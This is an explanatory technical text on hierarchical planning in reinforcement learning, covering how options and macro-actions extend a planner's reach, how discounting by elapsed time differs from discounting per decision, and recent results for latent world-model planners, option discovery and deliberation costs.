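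With primitive actions only, the planner compares $4^5$ = 1,024 sequences of five moves. Plans that go down the corridor score zero, because after five moves the robot would still be 55 moves from the far reward. The best plans enter the side room and collect the reward of 1, so the robot does that.

Now suppose the planner also has four options, one for each direction, that follow a corridor for twenty steps and never enter side rooms. This gives it eight choices at each decision. Three corridor options in a row cover sixty steps and reach the far reward, so this plan scores 10, while the plan that enters the side room still scores 1. The robot sets off down the corridor, and when it plans again after twenty steps, the far reward is two decisions away. The reward and the depth limit are the same, and only the length of the available actions has changed.

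The search is also much smaller than the one needed to find the far reward with single moves. With eight choices per decision, there are $8^3$ = 512 sequences of three decisions and 32,768 sequences of the full five. There are $4^{60}$ sequences of sixty single moves, or about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about $4 \times 10^{19}$ years.

The last comparison exaggerates the advantage, because many sequences lead to the same cell. At most 7,321 grid cells lie within sixty moves of the robot, so a planner that recognises repeated cells can skip most of the work. It would still have to look sixty decisions ahead, so it would exceed a limit of five decisions even if the search took little compute.

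A planner with five decisions and twenty-step options can cover up to 100 steps, but it can't reach every place within 100 steps. Suppose the far reward is in a side room three moves off the corridor, 63 steps from the start. The robot then needs three corridor options and three single moves, which is six decisions, so the planner can't find the reward. The limit $d\,k_{\max}$ is the most steps a plan can cover, and the options determine which places within that limit the planner can consider.

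### Discounting by time and by decision

We now repeat the example with γ = 0.9, so rewards lose value with delay. The near reward is three steps away and is worth $0.9^3$, or 0.729. The far reward is sixty steps away and is worth $10 \times 0.9^{60}$, or about 0.018. The near reward is worth about forty times as much. A planner whose search reaches both rewards therefore chooses the near one, whether it uses options or searches sixty single moves ahead.

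This result depends on discounting by elapsed time, with one factor of γ per primitive step. A planner could instead apply one factor of γ per decision, however long it lasts. Both rewards are three decisions away, so the near one is still worth 0.729, but the far one is worth $10 \times 0.9^3$, or 7.29, and the planner walks down the corridor.

The table shows the value of each journey under the two rules. The last row joins the three corridor options into one option of sixty steps.

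| Journey | Decisions | Value, discounting by elapsed time | Value, discounting by decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near reward, three single moves | 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Far reward, sixty single moves | 60 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Far reward, three twenty-step options | 3 | 0.018 | 7.29 |
| Far reward, one sixty-step option | 1 | 0.018 | 9.00 |

The robot makes the same sixty moves and collects the same reward in each of the last three rows. If the planner discounts by decision, the value of the journey rises from 0.018 to 9 only because the designer grouped the moves differently.

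Discounting by elapsed time avoids this because the exponents of γ add when one option follows another. Three corridor options in a row have a weight of $0.9^{20} \times 0.9^{20} \times 0.9^{20} = 0.9^{60}$, the same as sixty single moves. Likewise, if the first option lasts $k_1$ steps, a reward $j$ steps into the second has a weight of $\gamma^{k_1} \times \gamma^{j} = \gamma^{k_1 + j}$, which depends only on the total delay.

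The rule for joining option models carries this over to options with random outcomes. Take three options with reward lists $R_1$, $R_2$, $R_3$ and tables of discounted weights $P_1$, $P_2$, $P_3$. We can join the first two and then add the third, or join the last two and put the first in front:

$$(R_1 + P_1 R_2) + P_1 P_2 R_3 = R_1 + P_1 (R_2 + P_2 R_3)$$

The two sides are equal, and the combined weights are $P_1 P_2 P_3$ either way. So any behaviour has the same value however a designer divides it into options.

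When an option's duration is random, its average weight is different from the weight of its average duration. The option that stops with probability 0.01 at each step lasts 100 steps on average, and $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003. Its average weight is about 0.083, because the runs that end early keep most of their value and dominate the average. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, give a related formula for the discounted duration of such an option:

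$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma \kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability that the option continues at each step. With $\kappa = 0.99$ and no discounting, the formula gives 100, the average number of steps the option lasts. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives about 9. If the agent received a reward of 1 on every step of the option, it would collect about 100 on average, but the expected discounted total would be only about 9.

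Discounting by elapsed time makes distant rewards less valuable even when options make them easy to find, but a larger reward or a higher γ can offset this. In the example with γ = 0.9, the planner would choose the far reward if it were larger than about 406. If the far reward is 10, the planner chooses it when γ is above about 0.96. At γ = 0.99, the far reward has a discounted value of 5.47, compared with 0.97 for the near one. The depth limit kept a planner with single moves from finding the far reward at any value of γ. With options, the planner can find it, and its choice depends on γ and the size of the rewards.

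If γ is applied once per decision, it no longer corresponds to a fixed number of time steps. Under Murphy's conversion, a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten steps. With per-decision discounting, the horizon would be about ten decisions, or about 200 steps if they are all corridor options.

### Planners that count decisions

Some current systems discount once per decision. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) presents a planner for problems in which an agent chooses many items under a limited budget while the situation changes at random. In one test problem, the agent chooses which people in a network receive a message first, so that it spreads as widely as possible. In another, it chooses cities to visit on a route over several days.

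At each high-level decision, the planner searches ahead over subgoals and picks one. It then picks a budget, the maximum number of primitive actions the lower level may take toward that subgoal. The lower level may stop sooner, so the time between high-level decisions varies.

Wang and colleagues discount rewards by primitive step within each subgoal, but apply a single fixed factor between high-level decisions, however long the subgoal took. They call this an "algorithmic approximation" that makes the search simpler and training more stable, and acknowledge that the agent's preference for earlier rewards then depends on the number of decisions. Their model doesn't explicitly predict how long subgoals take, because they consider such predictions brittle, so the planner can't calculate the exact discount.

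This mixed rule also changes the choice in the two-reward example. Option models usually do not discount the reward on the very first step, which divides every value in the table above by 0.9 without changing the rankings. Discounted by elapsed time, the near reward is then worth 0.81 and the far one 0.02. Under the mixed rule with both factors at 0.9, the near reward is still worth 0.81. The far reward is discounted twice for the first two options and nineteen times for the steps inside the third, so it is worth $10 \times 0.9^{2} \times 0.9^{19}$, or about 1.09. The far reward is therefore worth more, though by a much smaller margin than when the planner discounts only by decision.

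Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far their rule can stray from discounting by elapsed time in a single step of planning. Let $\gamma_p$ be the discount per primitive step. The designer chooses a reference duration $\bar\mu$ and sets the discount per decision to $\gamma_p^{\bar\mu}$, which is exactly right for a subgoal that lasts $\bar\mu$ steps. For a subgoal with a random duration $\tau$ whose average is $\mu$, the error in its value is at most

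$$V_{\max} \, |\ln \gamma_p| \, \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + (\mu - \bar\mu)^2}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest value any state can have. The square root measures how far durations typically fall from the reference. Each step of difference changes the weight by at most $|\ln \gamma_p|$, so the error grows with that distance.

Suppose $V_{\max}$ is 10 and $\gamma_p$ is 0.99. If subgoals typically last within two steps of the reference duration, the error is at most about 0.2. If the reference duration is twenty steps and a subgoal always takes one, the bound rises to 1.9. Lowering $\gamma_p$ to 0.9 raises the bound for that one-step subgoal to 20, which is uninformative because no value in the problem exceeds 10.

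Choosing a better reference doesn't fix the two-reward example, because the planner chooses between single moves and twenty-step options, and one discount factor per decision can't fit both. With a reference of twenty steps, the discount per decision is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The far reward gets its correct value of 0.02. But the planner also discounts each single move as if it took twenty steps, so it values the near reward at about 0.015 instead of 0.81 and still chooses the far reward.

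In the two test problems above, the approximation is less strange than it looks in the formula, because each high-level decision stands for one day. The primitive actions are the individual choices of people or cities within that day, so a budget of five means five choices and still takes one day. One factor per decision is therefore one factor per day, and the planner treats delays in calendar time consistently. The budget also directly limits the number of primitive actions. In one setting, the agent has ten decisions and a total budget of 50, so it can make at most 50 choices however it divides them. The bound $d\,k_{\max}$ would allow 500 if a single decision could use the whole budget.

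Levy and colleagues also counted decisions rather than moves when they trained their agents. Each level receives a reward of $-1$ for each of its own choices until it reaches its goal, and it applies γ once per choice. The level above receives the same $-1$ for a subgoal that takes the ant two moves as for one that takes ten. Levy and colleagues chose this reward because they train each level as if the levels below it were already perfect, and without a model of the environment they can't know how many moves a perfect lower level would take. The upper levels therefore learn to reach the goal in as few subgoals as they can, which may not take the fewest moves. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, Silver and Ciosek gave a reward of $-1$ for every disc moved, so an option that solved the twelve-disc puzzle in 4,095 moves had a reward of $-4{,}095$ even though it was a single decision.

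A designer can encourage an agent to make fewer decisions without changing how it values delays. Harb and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty each time the agent switches options, to represent the computation needed to choose the next one. They keep γ for rewards and allow a second discount factor for the penalties. In the two-reward example with γ = 0.9, suppose each decision carries an undiscounted penalty of 0.01. The near reward is then worth 0.729 − 0.03, or about 0.70. The far reward is worth about −0.01 when the robot uses three corridor options and about −0.58 when it uses sixty single moves. The penalty makes the corridor options much better than single moves for reaching the far reward, but the planner still chooses the near reward.

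## Planners that search over macro-actions and subgoals

The robot in the two-reward example had a perfect model of its building and four options written by a designer. A robot that works from camera images usually has neither, so it has to learn from recordings how its actions change what the camera shows and which sequences of actions to treat as one decision. For this it needs a world model, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes as an internal simulator that learns the structure and dynamics of an environment. Several recent planners search over macro-actions inside such a simulator, and their results show how far macro-actions extend a planner's reach outside small grids.

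### Planning towards a picture

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and three research institutions, presents a two-level planner called HWM. It builds on flat planners, which have a single level and use a world model with two parts. An encoder turns a camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. The predictor learns from recorded video of robots, without rewards or labels, by comparing its estimates with what happened next.

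A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on the far side of a table. Let $z_1$ be the latent state of the current image, $z_g$ that of the goal picture, and $F$ the predictor. The planner looks for the $h$ actions that minimise

$$\left\| F(a_1, \dots, a_h;\, z_1) - z_g \right\|$$

which is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. No reward arrives along the way, so the choice depends entirely on a kind of leaf value, the closeness of the final state to the goal picture.

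Closeness to the goal picture can be a poor guide to how much work remains. To move a cup, the arm must first go to the cup, which can take the arm away from its position in the goal picture. A planner that looks only a few actions ahead gets stuck, because every useful movement makes the score worse. Looking further ahead brings back accumulating errors and a much larger search.

The actions are continuous, such as how far to move the gripper, so the planner can't list every sequence. On the robot arm, the flat planner samples 2,400 sequences from a bell-shaped distribution and scores them with the world model. It then fits a new distribution to the best 20 and repeats this 15 times.

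### A coarser model on top

HWM adds a second, coarser predictor that covers longer stretches of time. The researchers trained it on clips from the same kind of recordings and picked a few moments in each clip as waypoints. An action encoder compresses all the primitive actions between two waypoints into a short list of numbers (only four for the robot arm), called a macro-action. The coarse predictor learns to estimate the latent state at the next waypoint from the current state and the macro-action. The encoder and the coarse predictor learn together, so the macro-action comes to hold whatever helps predict where the stretch of movement ends.

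Both predictors describe the scene with the same latent states, so the fine model can aim directly at a state that the coarse model predicted. Each round of planning has four steps:

1. A high-level search looks for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal.
2. The planner takes the state predicted after the first macro-action as the subgoal.
3. A low-level search looks for primitive actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the subgoal.
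4. The robot carries out the beginning of that low-level plan and takes a new picture, and both searches start again.

An option includes a policy that picks the primitive actions, but HWM's planner uses macro-actions only to predict where a stretch of movement would lead. A low-level search then finds the primitive actions to get there. Each macro-action is four numbers with no initiation set or termination condition, so the high-level search could try values that correspond to no real movement. To prevent this, HWM starts the search from the average and spread of the macro-actions it recorded in training, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2% of values for each number.

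### What the second level added

HWM was tested on a real seven-jointed robot arm, with a single goal picture for each task. The models had learned from about 130 hours of unlabelled video. HWM picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 35 of 50 trials (70%), while the flat planner, which used the same fine model, failed in all 50. With a box, HWM succeeded in 60% of trials and the flat planner in none. HWM also opened or closed drawers in about 70% of trials, against about 30% for the flat planner.

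The 50 trials covered ten arrangements of start and goal, with five trials each, and the outcome hardly varied within an arrangement. Six of the ten cup arrangements worked every time and two never did. The reported 95% confidence interval for the cup, 55% to 82%, treats the trials as independent. If we instead count seven successes in ten arrangements, the interval is about 35% to 93%. The advantage over the flat planner is clear, but 70% is a rough estimate of how HWM would do on new arrangements.

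In another test, the researchers gave the flat planner an extra picture of the arm grasping the object and had it reach that picture first and the goal second. It then succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The fine model was therefore good enough, and the planner had failed because it couldn't find the intermediate state. HWM also reached 80% when given the same pictures, ten percentage points higher with the cup and twenty higher with the box than when it had to find its own subgoals.

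The baseline that scored zero is also unusually weak at this kind of task. A robot policy called π0.5-DROID, which takes instructions in words and learned from far more data, succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box.

The researchers varied the distance to the goal in two simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and the distance is the number of time steps between the start and the goal in a recording. In the other task, a maze, the distance is the length of the shortest path in grid cells.

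| Task | Distance to goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The second level made little difference on short tasks but a large difference on long ones. The gap in the hardest maze range may be smaller than it looks, since a flat planner with a model of the original size reached 63% in a separate comparison in the same work. That comparison also rules out parameter count as the reason HWM wins, because enlarging the flat Push-T model to slightly more parameters than HWM has in total lowered its success at 75 steps to 15%.

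HWM also needed as little as a third of the flat planner's planning compute to match or exceed its success. It benefits from searching over fewer numbers. In the maze, describing each stretch of movement by its full list of primitive actions, instead of a compressed version, lowered success in the hardest range from 83% to 37%.

Earlier, we calculated that a fifty-step prediction would stay accurate far more often with five ten-step options than with fifty single steps, if each option model were as reliable as the one-step model. On the robot recordings, HWM's fine model predicted more accurately than its coarse model up to about one second ahead. Beyond a second and a half, a single coarse prediction had a lower error than a chain of fine ones, so the coarse model helps only when the plan is long enough.

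### How long one macro-action lasts

The planners' settings include a planning depth for each level.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM, high level | HWM, low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Maze, 13–16 cells | 250 | 47 | 10 |

The table alone isn't enough to work out how much time a plan covers. In the maze, waypoints are exactly ten time steps apart, so 47 macro-actions cover 470 steps. On the robot arm, clips last between a third of a second and four seconds and the middle waypoint falls at a random moment, so a macro-action can cover anything from a fraction of a second to almost four seconds. Each of the flat Push-T planner's 15 decisions is a block of five primitive actions, so its plans cover all 75 steps, but it still fails five times out of six.

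The duration of a macro-action depends on how the researchers prepared the training data. In the maze, they trained versions with different waypoint spacings, from 6 to 14 steps. A plan of 47 macro-actions would cover 282 steps at the shortest spacing and 658 at the longest, but a cap on planning depth would apply equally to both plans. Success in the hardest range rose from 50% at a spacing of 6 to 78% at 12, then dipped to 75% at 14, so developers have a reason to lengthen macro-actions up to a point.

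HWM's plans don't show how long they will take either, because its coarse predictor, unlike an option model, outputs only the state at the next waypoint. A two-step plan for the robot arm gives the arm's expected positions but not when it will reach them. No macro-action in training lasted more than four seconds, which sets a rough maximum for each step. This maximum works like the $k_{\max}$ in the bound on covered time, but it comes from the training data and isn't strict, because the search may still try combinations of numbers that no recording produced.

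### More levels, and a separate description for each

HWM uses one kind of latent state at both levels, while *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own and trains all levels together. Each higher level's encoder takes the latent states of the level below and keeps what that higher level can predict over its longer steps. In the simulated tasks, a prediction at the lowest level covers five time steps and the span doubles with every level, so one decision at the third level stands for 20 primitive actions.

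The largest gain came in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot must cross using camera images and joint readings. The flat planner succeeded in 18% of trials, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four. The three-level planner also used less compute than the flat one. When all three levels shared one kind of latent state, as in HWM, the success rate was only a little more than half of 73%. Using a different kind of latent state at each level made little difference in two of the other three simulated tasks.

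The higher levels drop details that change too fast to predict. In the ant maze, they keep the robot's position but not the pose of its legs, which swing back and forth many times while the body moves a short distance. Distance to the goal is therefore a better guide at the higher levels, where it falls smoothly along the corridors, than at the lowest level, where it hardly changes until the ant is near the goal.

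Zhang and colleagues tested a flat planner that searched with the lowest-level model but measured its distance to the goal in a higher level's terms. With the three-level model, this better distance measure alone led to success in at most 22% of trials. The rest of the gain came from splitting the task into subgoals. In recordings of expert runs, the distance to the final goal often stalls or grows, while the distance to the next subgoal falls almost steadily, so a low-level search that aims at the next subgoal gets stuck less often.

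Adding levels failed on Push-T, where three-level planners did poorly however much compute they had. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the recordings. Each training clip must fit inside one recorded episode, and the shortest usable clip grows from 16 time steps for a flat model to 61 for three levels and 121 for four. Push-T episodes last about 125 steps on average, so a three-level model could use 58% of the flat model's training examples and a four-level model could use 14%. To learn macro-actions that last an hour, a planner of this type would need unbroken recordings of at least several hours.

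Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of real robots. They compared the planned paths with those of human operators in 16 clips, but did not run the plans on a robot. Adding a second level brought the plans closer to the human paths.

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) removes the high-level search. A small learned module takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps remaining, and the coarse model uses its output to produce a subgoal directly. Only the low-level planner still searches. The system can pursue a distant goal without comparing sequences of macro-actions, so a cap on high-level planning depth does not constrain it, much as a learned leaf value undermines a depth limit.

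### Searching a tree of ready-made movements

HWM learns its macro-actions as lists of numbers. VLAPS, the planner in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (Neary, Younis and colleagues, 2025), instead uses short sequences of real motor commands from a vision-language-action policy. Such a policy is a neural network that receives a camera image and an instruction such as "place the orange juice in the basket" and outputs one of these sequences without comparing alternatives. Neary and colleagues collected about 2,000 sequences from one policy, and each serves as a macro-action.

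VLAPS builds a tree of possible futures in a simulator. At each state in the tree, it draws a few macro-actions from the collection $\Phi$. If the policy itself would choose $u^{*}$ in that state, the chance of drawing $u$ is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{-\alpha \rho(u,\,u^{*})}}{\sum_{v \in \Phi} e^{-\alpha \rho(v,\,u^{*})}} + \frac{\epsilon}{|\Phi|}$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance between two sequences of commands. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the draws closer to the policy's own choice, and $\epsilon$ gives every macro-action a small chance of being drawn. The planner simulates each macro-action it has drawn, then lets the policy continue alone in simulation until the run completes the task or reaches a maximum length. If a run succeeds, the robot carries out the macro-actions that led to that success. If none succeeds within the search budget, the robot carries out the macro-action that the search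 visited most often, and the planner searches again.

Without the policy's guidance, the search would be infeasible. Neary and colleagues report that successful plans were typically around 100 levels deep, and a full tree of that depth with 2,000 branches at every state would have about $2000^{100}$ nodes. VLAPS also considers outcomes beyond the depth of the tree, because the simulated runs at the ends of the branches continue past the last macro-action.

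The gains from VLAPS depended on how good the policy was to begin with. On one set of simulated tasks, a partly trained policy succeeded 6% of the time alone and 73% with VLAPS, the largest gain in the study. Successful attempts took 145 seconds on average with VLAPS, compared with 9 seconds for the policy alone, and Neary and colleagues limited each attempt to 600 seconds. A policy at an early stage of training that always failed alone succeeded with VLAPS in 2% of trials on the same tasks and in none on two other sets. On another set, a well-trained policy succeeded 91% of the time with or without VLAPS. All the tests were in simulation, with an accurate model of the environment. A real robot would have to plan with an imperfect model, and its gains would probably be smaller.

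The same approach can help a robot that is unsure of its own position or the state of its surroundings. Planning is harder in this case because the planner has to account for every observation the robot might make along the way. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *Think Fast and Far* that planners of this type tend to perform poorly beyond about 15 steps. Their own planner uses a very fast path-finding program to generate macro-actions while the robot operates. They tested it on problems that require looking up to 3,000 primitive actions ahead to tell which action is best, and it succeeded more often than the other planners on all of them.

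### When an extra level makes planning worse

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether adding a second level helps an existing planner. They froze the weights of LeWorldModel, a compact flat planner, and added a coarse model and a high-level search in the style of HWM. On Push-T, they tried a range of settings for each planner and reported each planner's best average over three runs of 50 episodes.

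| Distance to goal | Flat planner | With a second level | With a second level and a restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |

The planner with an unrestricted second level did worse at every distance, including those where hierarchy should help most. To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced its subgoals with states taken from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, far above the flat planner's rate. The low-level planner could therefore reach good subgoals, and the problem was that the second level chose poor ones.

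They then looked at the coarse model's predictions over two macro-actions. With macro-actions from real recordings, its error was 0.081 for the intermediate state and 0.216 for the final one. With macro-actions chosen by the search, the final-state error fell to 0.011, but the intermediate-state error rose to 0.347. The search had found macro-actions for which the model predicted an almost perfect final state but an intermediate state that did not match any sensible course of action.

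This can happen because the high-level search scores a plan only by its final state, but the low-level planner receives only the first state. The score doesn't measure whether the first state is sensible, so the search can choose a plan that distorts it. Distorted states arise when the search tries macro-actions unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions are unreliable. A more thorough search finds more of these errors.

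Caselli and colleagues therefore restricted the high-level search to small variations on macro-actions from real recordings. The last column shows the results, including a gain of almost 15 points over the flat planner at 75 steps. HWM may have avoided the same failure partly because it had a milder restriction from the start, a cut-off of extreme values. It also used much larger models. Caselli and colleagues say their results do not show a general weakness of hierarchy. In another simulated task, moving a cube, even the unrestricted second level helped at 75 steps, raising success from 53.3% to 66.7%.

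Longer high-level plans did not help on Push-T. Even with the restriction, planning three macro-actions ahead gave 20.7% at 50 steps and 12.7% at 75, less than the flat planner. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) treats both HWM and Caselli and colleagues' planner as close precedents for its own. It changes the latent space in which the search scores candidates, whereas Caselli and colleagues changed which candidates the search may consider.

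Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) had already questioned the source of hierarchy's gains in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, which tested the claimed benefits separately on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. They traced most of the gain to better exploration, as agents with hierarchies tried out more of their environment while learning. Simpler agents with exploration methods borrowed from hierarchy performed about as well. That explanation doesn't apply to HWM, which learns from existing recordings and doesn't explore during training. Its gains have to come from prediction and search, which are also where Caselli and colleagues found the faults.

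### Reliability as a limit on length

A long plan can also fail when the agent carries it out. If each option succeeds with probability $p$, failures are independent and every option has to succeed, then a plan of $n$ options succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 90% per option, a plan of ten options succeeds about 35% of the time. A plan with at least an even chance of success can have at most six options if each succeeds 90% of the time, and at most 68 if each succeeds 99% of the time.

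Grouping primitive actions into options doesn't improve these odds by itself. Suppose every primitive action has a 1% chance of failing. An option of ten actions then succeeds about 90% of the time, and ten such options succeed about 37% of the time, the same as a hundred separate actions. Options improve reliability when they correct their own mistakes, as a door-opening policy does when it grasps a knob again. If an agent notices every failure and can retry each option once, and no failure does irreversible damage such as breaking a cup, each option's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, and the ten-option plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

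On Push-T, HWM succeeded 89% of the time at 25 steps. Under this rule, which treats longer tasks as independent stretches of 25 steps, it would succeed 79% of the time at 50 steps and 70% at 75. Its measured rates were 78% and 61%. The flat planner succeeded 84% of the time at 25 steps, which would give 71% and 59%, but its measured rates were 55% and 17%. HWM stays close to the rule up to 50 steps, whereas the flat planner is already well below it at 50, as we would expect if its search gets worse with distance.

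The reliability of each option limits how many decisions a successful plan can contain more directly than how much time it can cover. If a plan has six options that each succeed 90% of the time, its chance of success is the same whether each option takes a minute or a month. Longer options are often less reliable, though, which is the practical reason long macro-actions are hard to build.

An unreliable agent can still act. In the ten-option plan, it has about a 24% chance of completing at least five options and then failing. Any changes made by the completed options remain unless someone reverses them.

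### Reading a plan of subgoals

A hierarchical plan can be easier for a person to check. For the 75-step Push-T task, HWM's high-level plan has five predicted states, while the primitive plan has 75 commands of two numbers each. The researchers trained a separate decoder that turns the predicted states into pictures, so a person can see the block in five positions and judge whether the sequence makes sense. Similar pictures helped Caselli and colleagues find their planner's fault, because the bad subgoals were blurred and did not match any position the block could reach.

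The pictures have limits as evidence. HWM doesn't use them for planning. They show the decoder's reconstruction of a state, and the planner may rely on features that the decoder renders badly. In the ant maze, a picture from the highest level shows where the ant will be but not how its legs will move. A subgoal also doesn't specify what happens on the way to it. The list "hand at the cup, cup on the shelf" would be the same if the low-level planner's actions knocked over a vase between the two.

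A planner that replans constantly may also drop a list of subgoals that somebody has approved. HWM pursues only the first subgoal and searches for a new sequence at every round. Caselli and colleagues instead had the planner make its list once and work through it in order. With the restricted search, this raised success from 48.7% to 64.0% at 50 steps, so in that case a list that a person could approve in advance also worked better. At 75 steps, it lowered success from 32.7% to 22.0%, because a planner that keeps to its list can't correct a bad subgoal.

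## How agents learn longer actions, and what a decision budget rewards

For the planners above, researchers chose the typical length of the macro-actions before planning began. An agent that keeps learning can add longer ones. The robot in the two-reward example could cover at most 100 steps with five decisions. If it later learns a 200-step option, five decisions can cover up to 1,000 steps.

### Finding options from experience

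Researchers call the search for useful options option discovery. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, describe many discovery methods as versions of one loop:

1. The agent collects experience, at first by choosing actions at random.
2. It learns a representation, which is a way of describing each state that reflects how the environment behaves.
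3. It derives an internal reward from the representation. This reward is separate from the reward for the task and defines what the new option should achieve.
4. It learns a policy that maximises the internal reward, and this becomes the option's policy.
5. It sets where the option can start and where it stops, and adds the option to its action set.

The agent then repeats the loop with the new option available, so it collects different experience and can discover more complex options. The loop doesn't require a task, so an agent can build up long options before it has a goal.

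Machado and colleagues use the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. For a given policy, its entry for a pair of states $s$ and $s'$ is

$$\Psi(s, s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, p_t(s' \mid s)$$

Here $p_t(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ is in $s'$ after $t$ steps, so the entry is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but have very different entries, because the agent must take a long detour between them.

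In a corridor of five cells, the agent moves left or right at random and stays put when it bumps into an end. With γ = 0.9, the entries for the leftmost cell are about 3.8, 2.5, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9. The agent can learn these numbers without a model of the corridor. After each move, it adjusts the entries of the cell it left towards a count of 1 for that cell plus γ times the entries of the cell it reached.

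One family of methods gets the internal reward from the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per state, that multiplication by the table only rescales. The eigenvector with the largest scaling factor has the same number for every cell, so it gives the agent no direction. The eigenvector with the second-largest factor is about −0.95, −0.59, 0, 0.59 and 0.95 from left to right. The internal reward for a move is the change in this number, so moving right gives a positive reward and moving back gives an equal negative one. The learned policy therefore walks right, and the option stops in the last cell, where no move gives a positive reward. Reversing the signs gives a second option that walks to the left end.

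Options like these, known as eigenoptions, can take an agent across an environment in far fewer steps than random movement. In a corridor of 61 cells, an agent that moves at random needs 3,660 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while the option needs 60. The option's length depends on how much of the environment the agent knows, so it can grow as the agent explores.

Machado and colleagues illustrate two rounds of the loop with an experiment by Jinnai and colleagues (2020), in which an agent steers a ball around obstacles. In the first round, random actions rarely got the ball through the narrow passages. The agent then discovered an option that took the ball to the edge of the region it had already visited. In the second round, the agent chose at random between the primitive actions and this option, and reached areas it had rarely reached in the first round.

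Researchers haven't settled which options are worth keeping. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what counts as good temporal structure, or which problems benefit from finding it.

### Options that stop at once, or never

Other methods skip the internal reward and learn options directly from the task reward. The option-critic, by Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017), trains the options' policies, their stopping probabilities and the choice between options together. Options trained this way can degenerate. They may learn to stop after every step, which makes them no different from primitive actions, or one option may learn never to stop, so that it handles the whole task and the others go unused.

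Neither outcome has to reduce the agent's reward, since primitive actions alone can already achieve the best possible result. Options also collapse into single steps because of how the option-critic learns when to stop them. At each step, it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again. If the agent almost always chooses the best option, continuing can hardly be better than choosing again, but it can easily be worse. Small errors in the value estimates will often make another option look slightly better, and the learner then raises the probability of stopping the current one.

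Language-model agents can fail in both ways too. In *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents may issue several commands each time they call the model. With standard training, which rewards only success at the end of the task, the agents either went back to one command per call or committed to sequences so long that they succeeded less often. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the single reward at the end, which contains no information about where one sequence should stop and the next begin.

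In a method called SPACE, the model divides each successful run into subtasks and writes a short program for each. Training then teaches the agent to end its action sequences where the programs end. Tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. Success rose by between 7.0% and 31.3% over the strongest competing method in each setting, and the number of calls to the model fell by up to 78.9%.

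### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues penalize the agent for switching options, to keep the options from shrinking to single steps. They call this penalty a deliberation cost. Following an option takes less computation than choosing one, so a good set of options should let the agent choose less often.

They first write this as a limit: maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost of switching below some number $k$. Solving the problem in this form is expensive and doesn't fit their learning method, so they replace the limit with a price:

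$$J = \sum_{s,o} \alpha(s,o)\left[\,Q(s,o) - \eta\, D(s,o)\right]$$

Here $\alpha(s,o)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ with option $o$, $Q(s,o)$ is the expected discounted reward from there, $D(s,o)$ is the expected discounted number of switches, and $\eta$ is the penalty per switch. Capping the number of switches and penalizing each switch are therefore two versions of the same idea.

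Without the penalty $\eta$, the learner makes stopping an option more likely whenever choosing again is worth more than continuing. With the penalty, choosing again must be worth more by at least $\eta$. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.02 and continuing is worth 1.00, the learner makes stopping less likely when choosing again is worth 1.01 and more likely when it is worth 1.04.

Harb and colleagues tested this on four Atari video games. Without a charge, the probability that an option would stop at each step quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted one step. As they raised the charge, $\eta$, from 0 to 0.03, the average probability of stopping fell by amounts that varied between games. They don't report how many steps the options lasted, but a lower probability of stopping means longer options. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, options trained with a charge ended mostly at intersections,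 where the agent had to decide which way to go.

The final scores, when the learner counted only the charge for the next possible switch, were as follows:

| Charge per switch (η) | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

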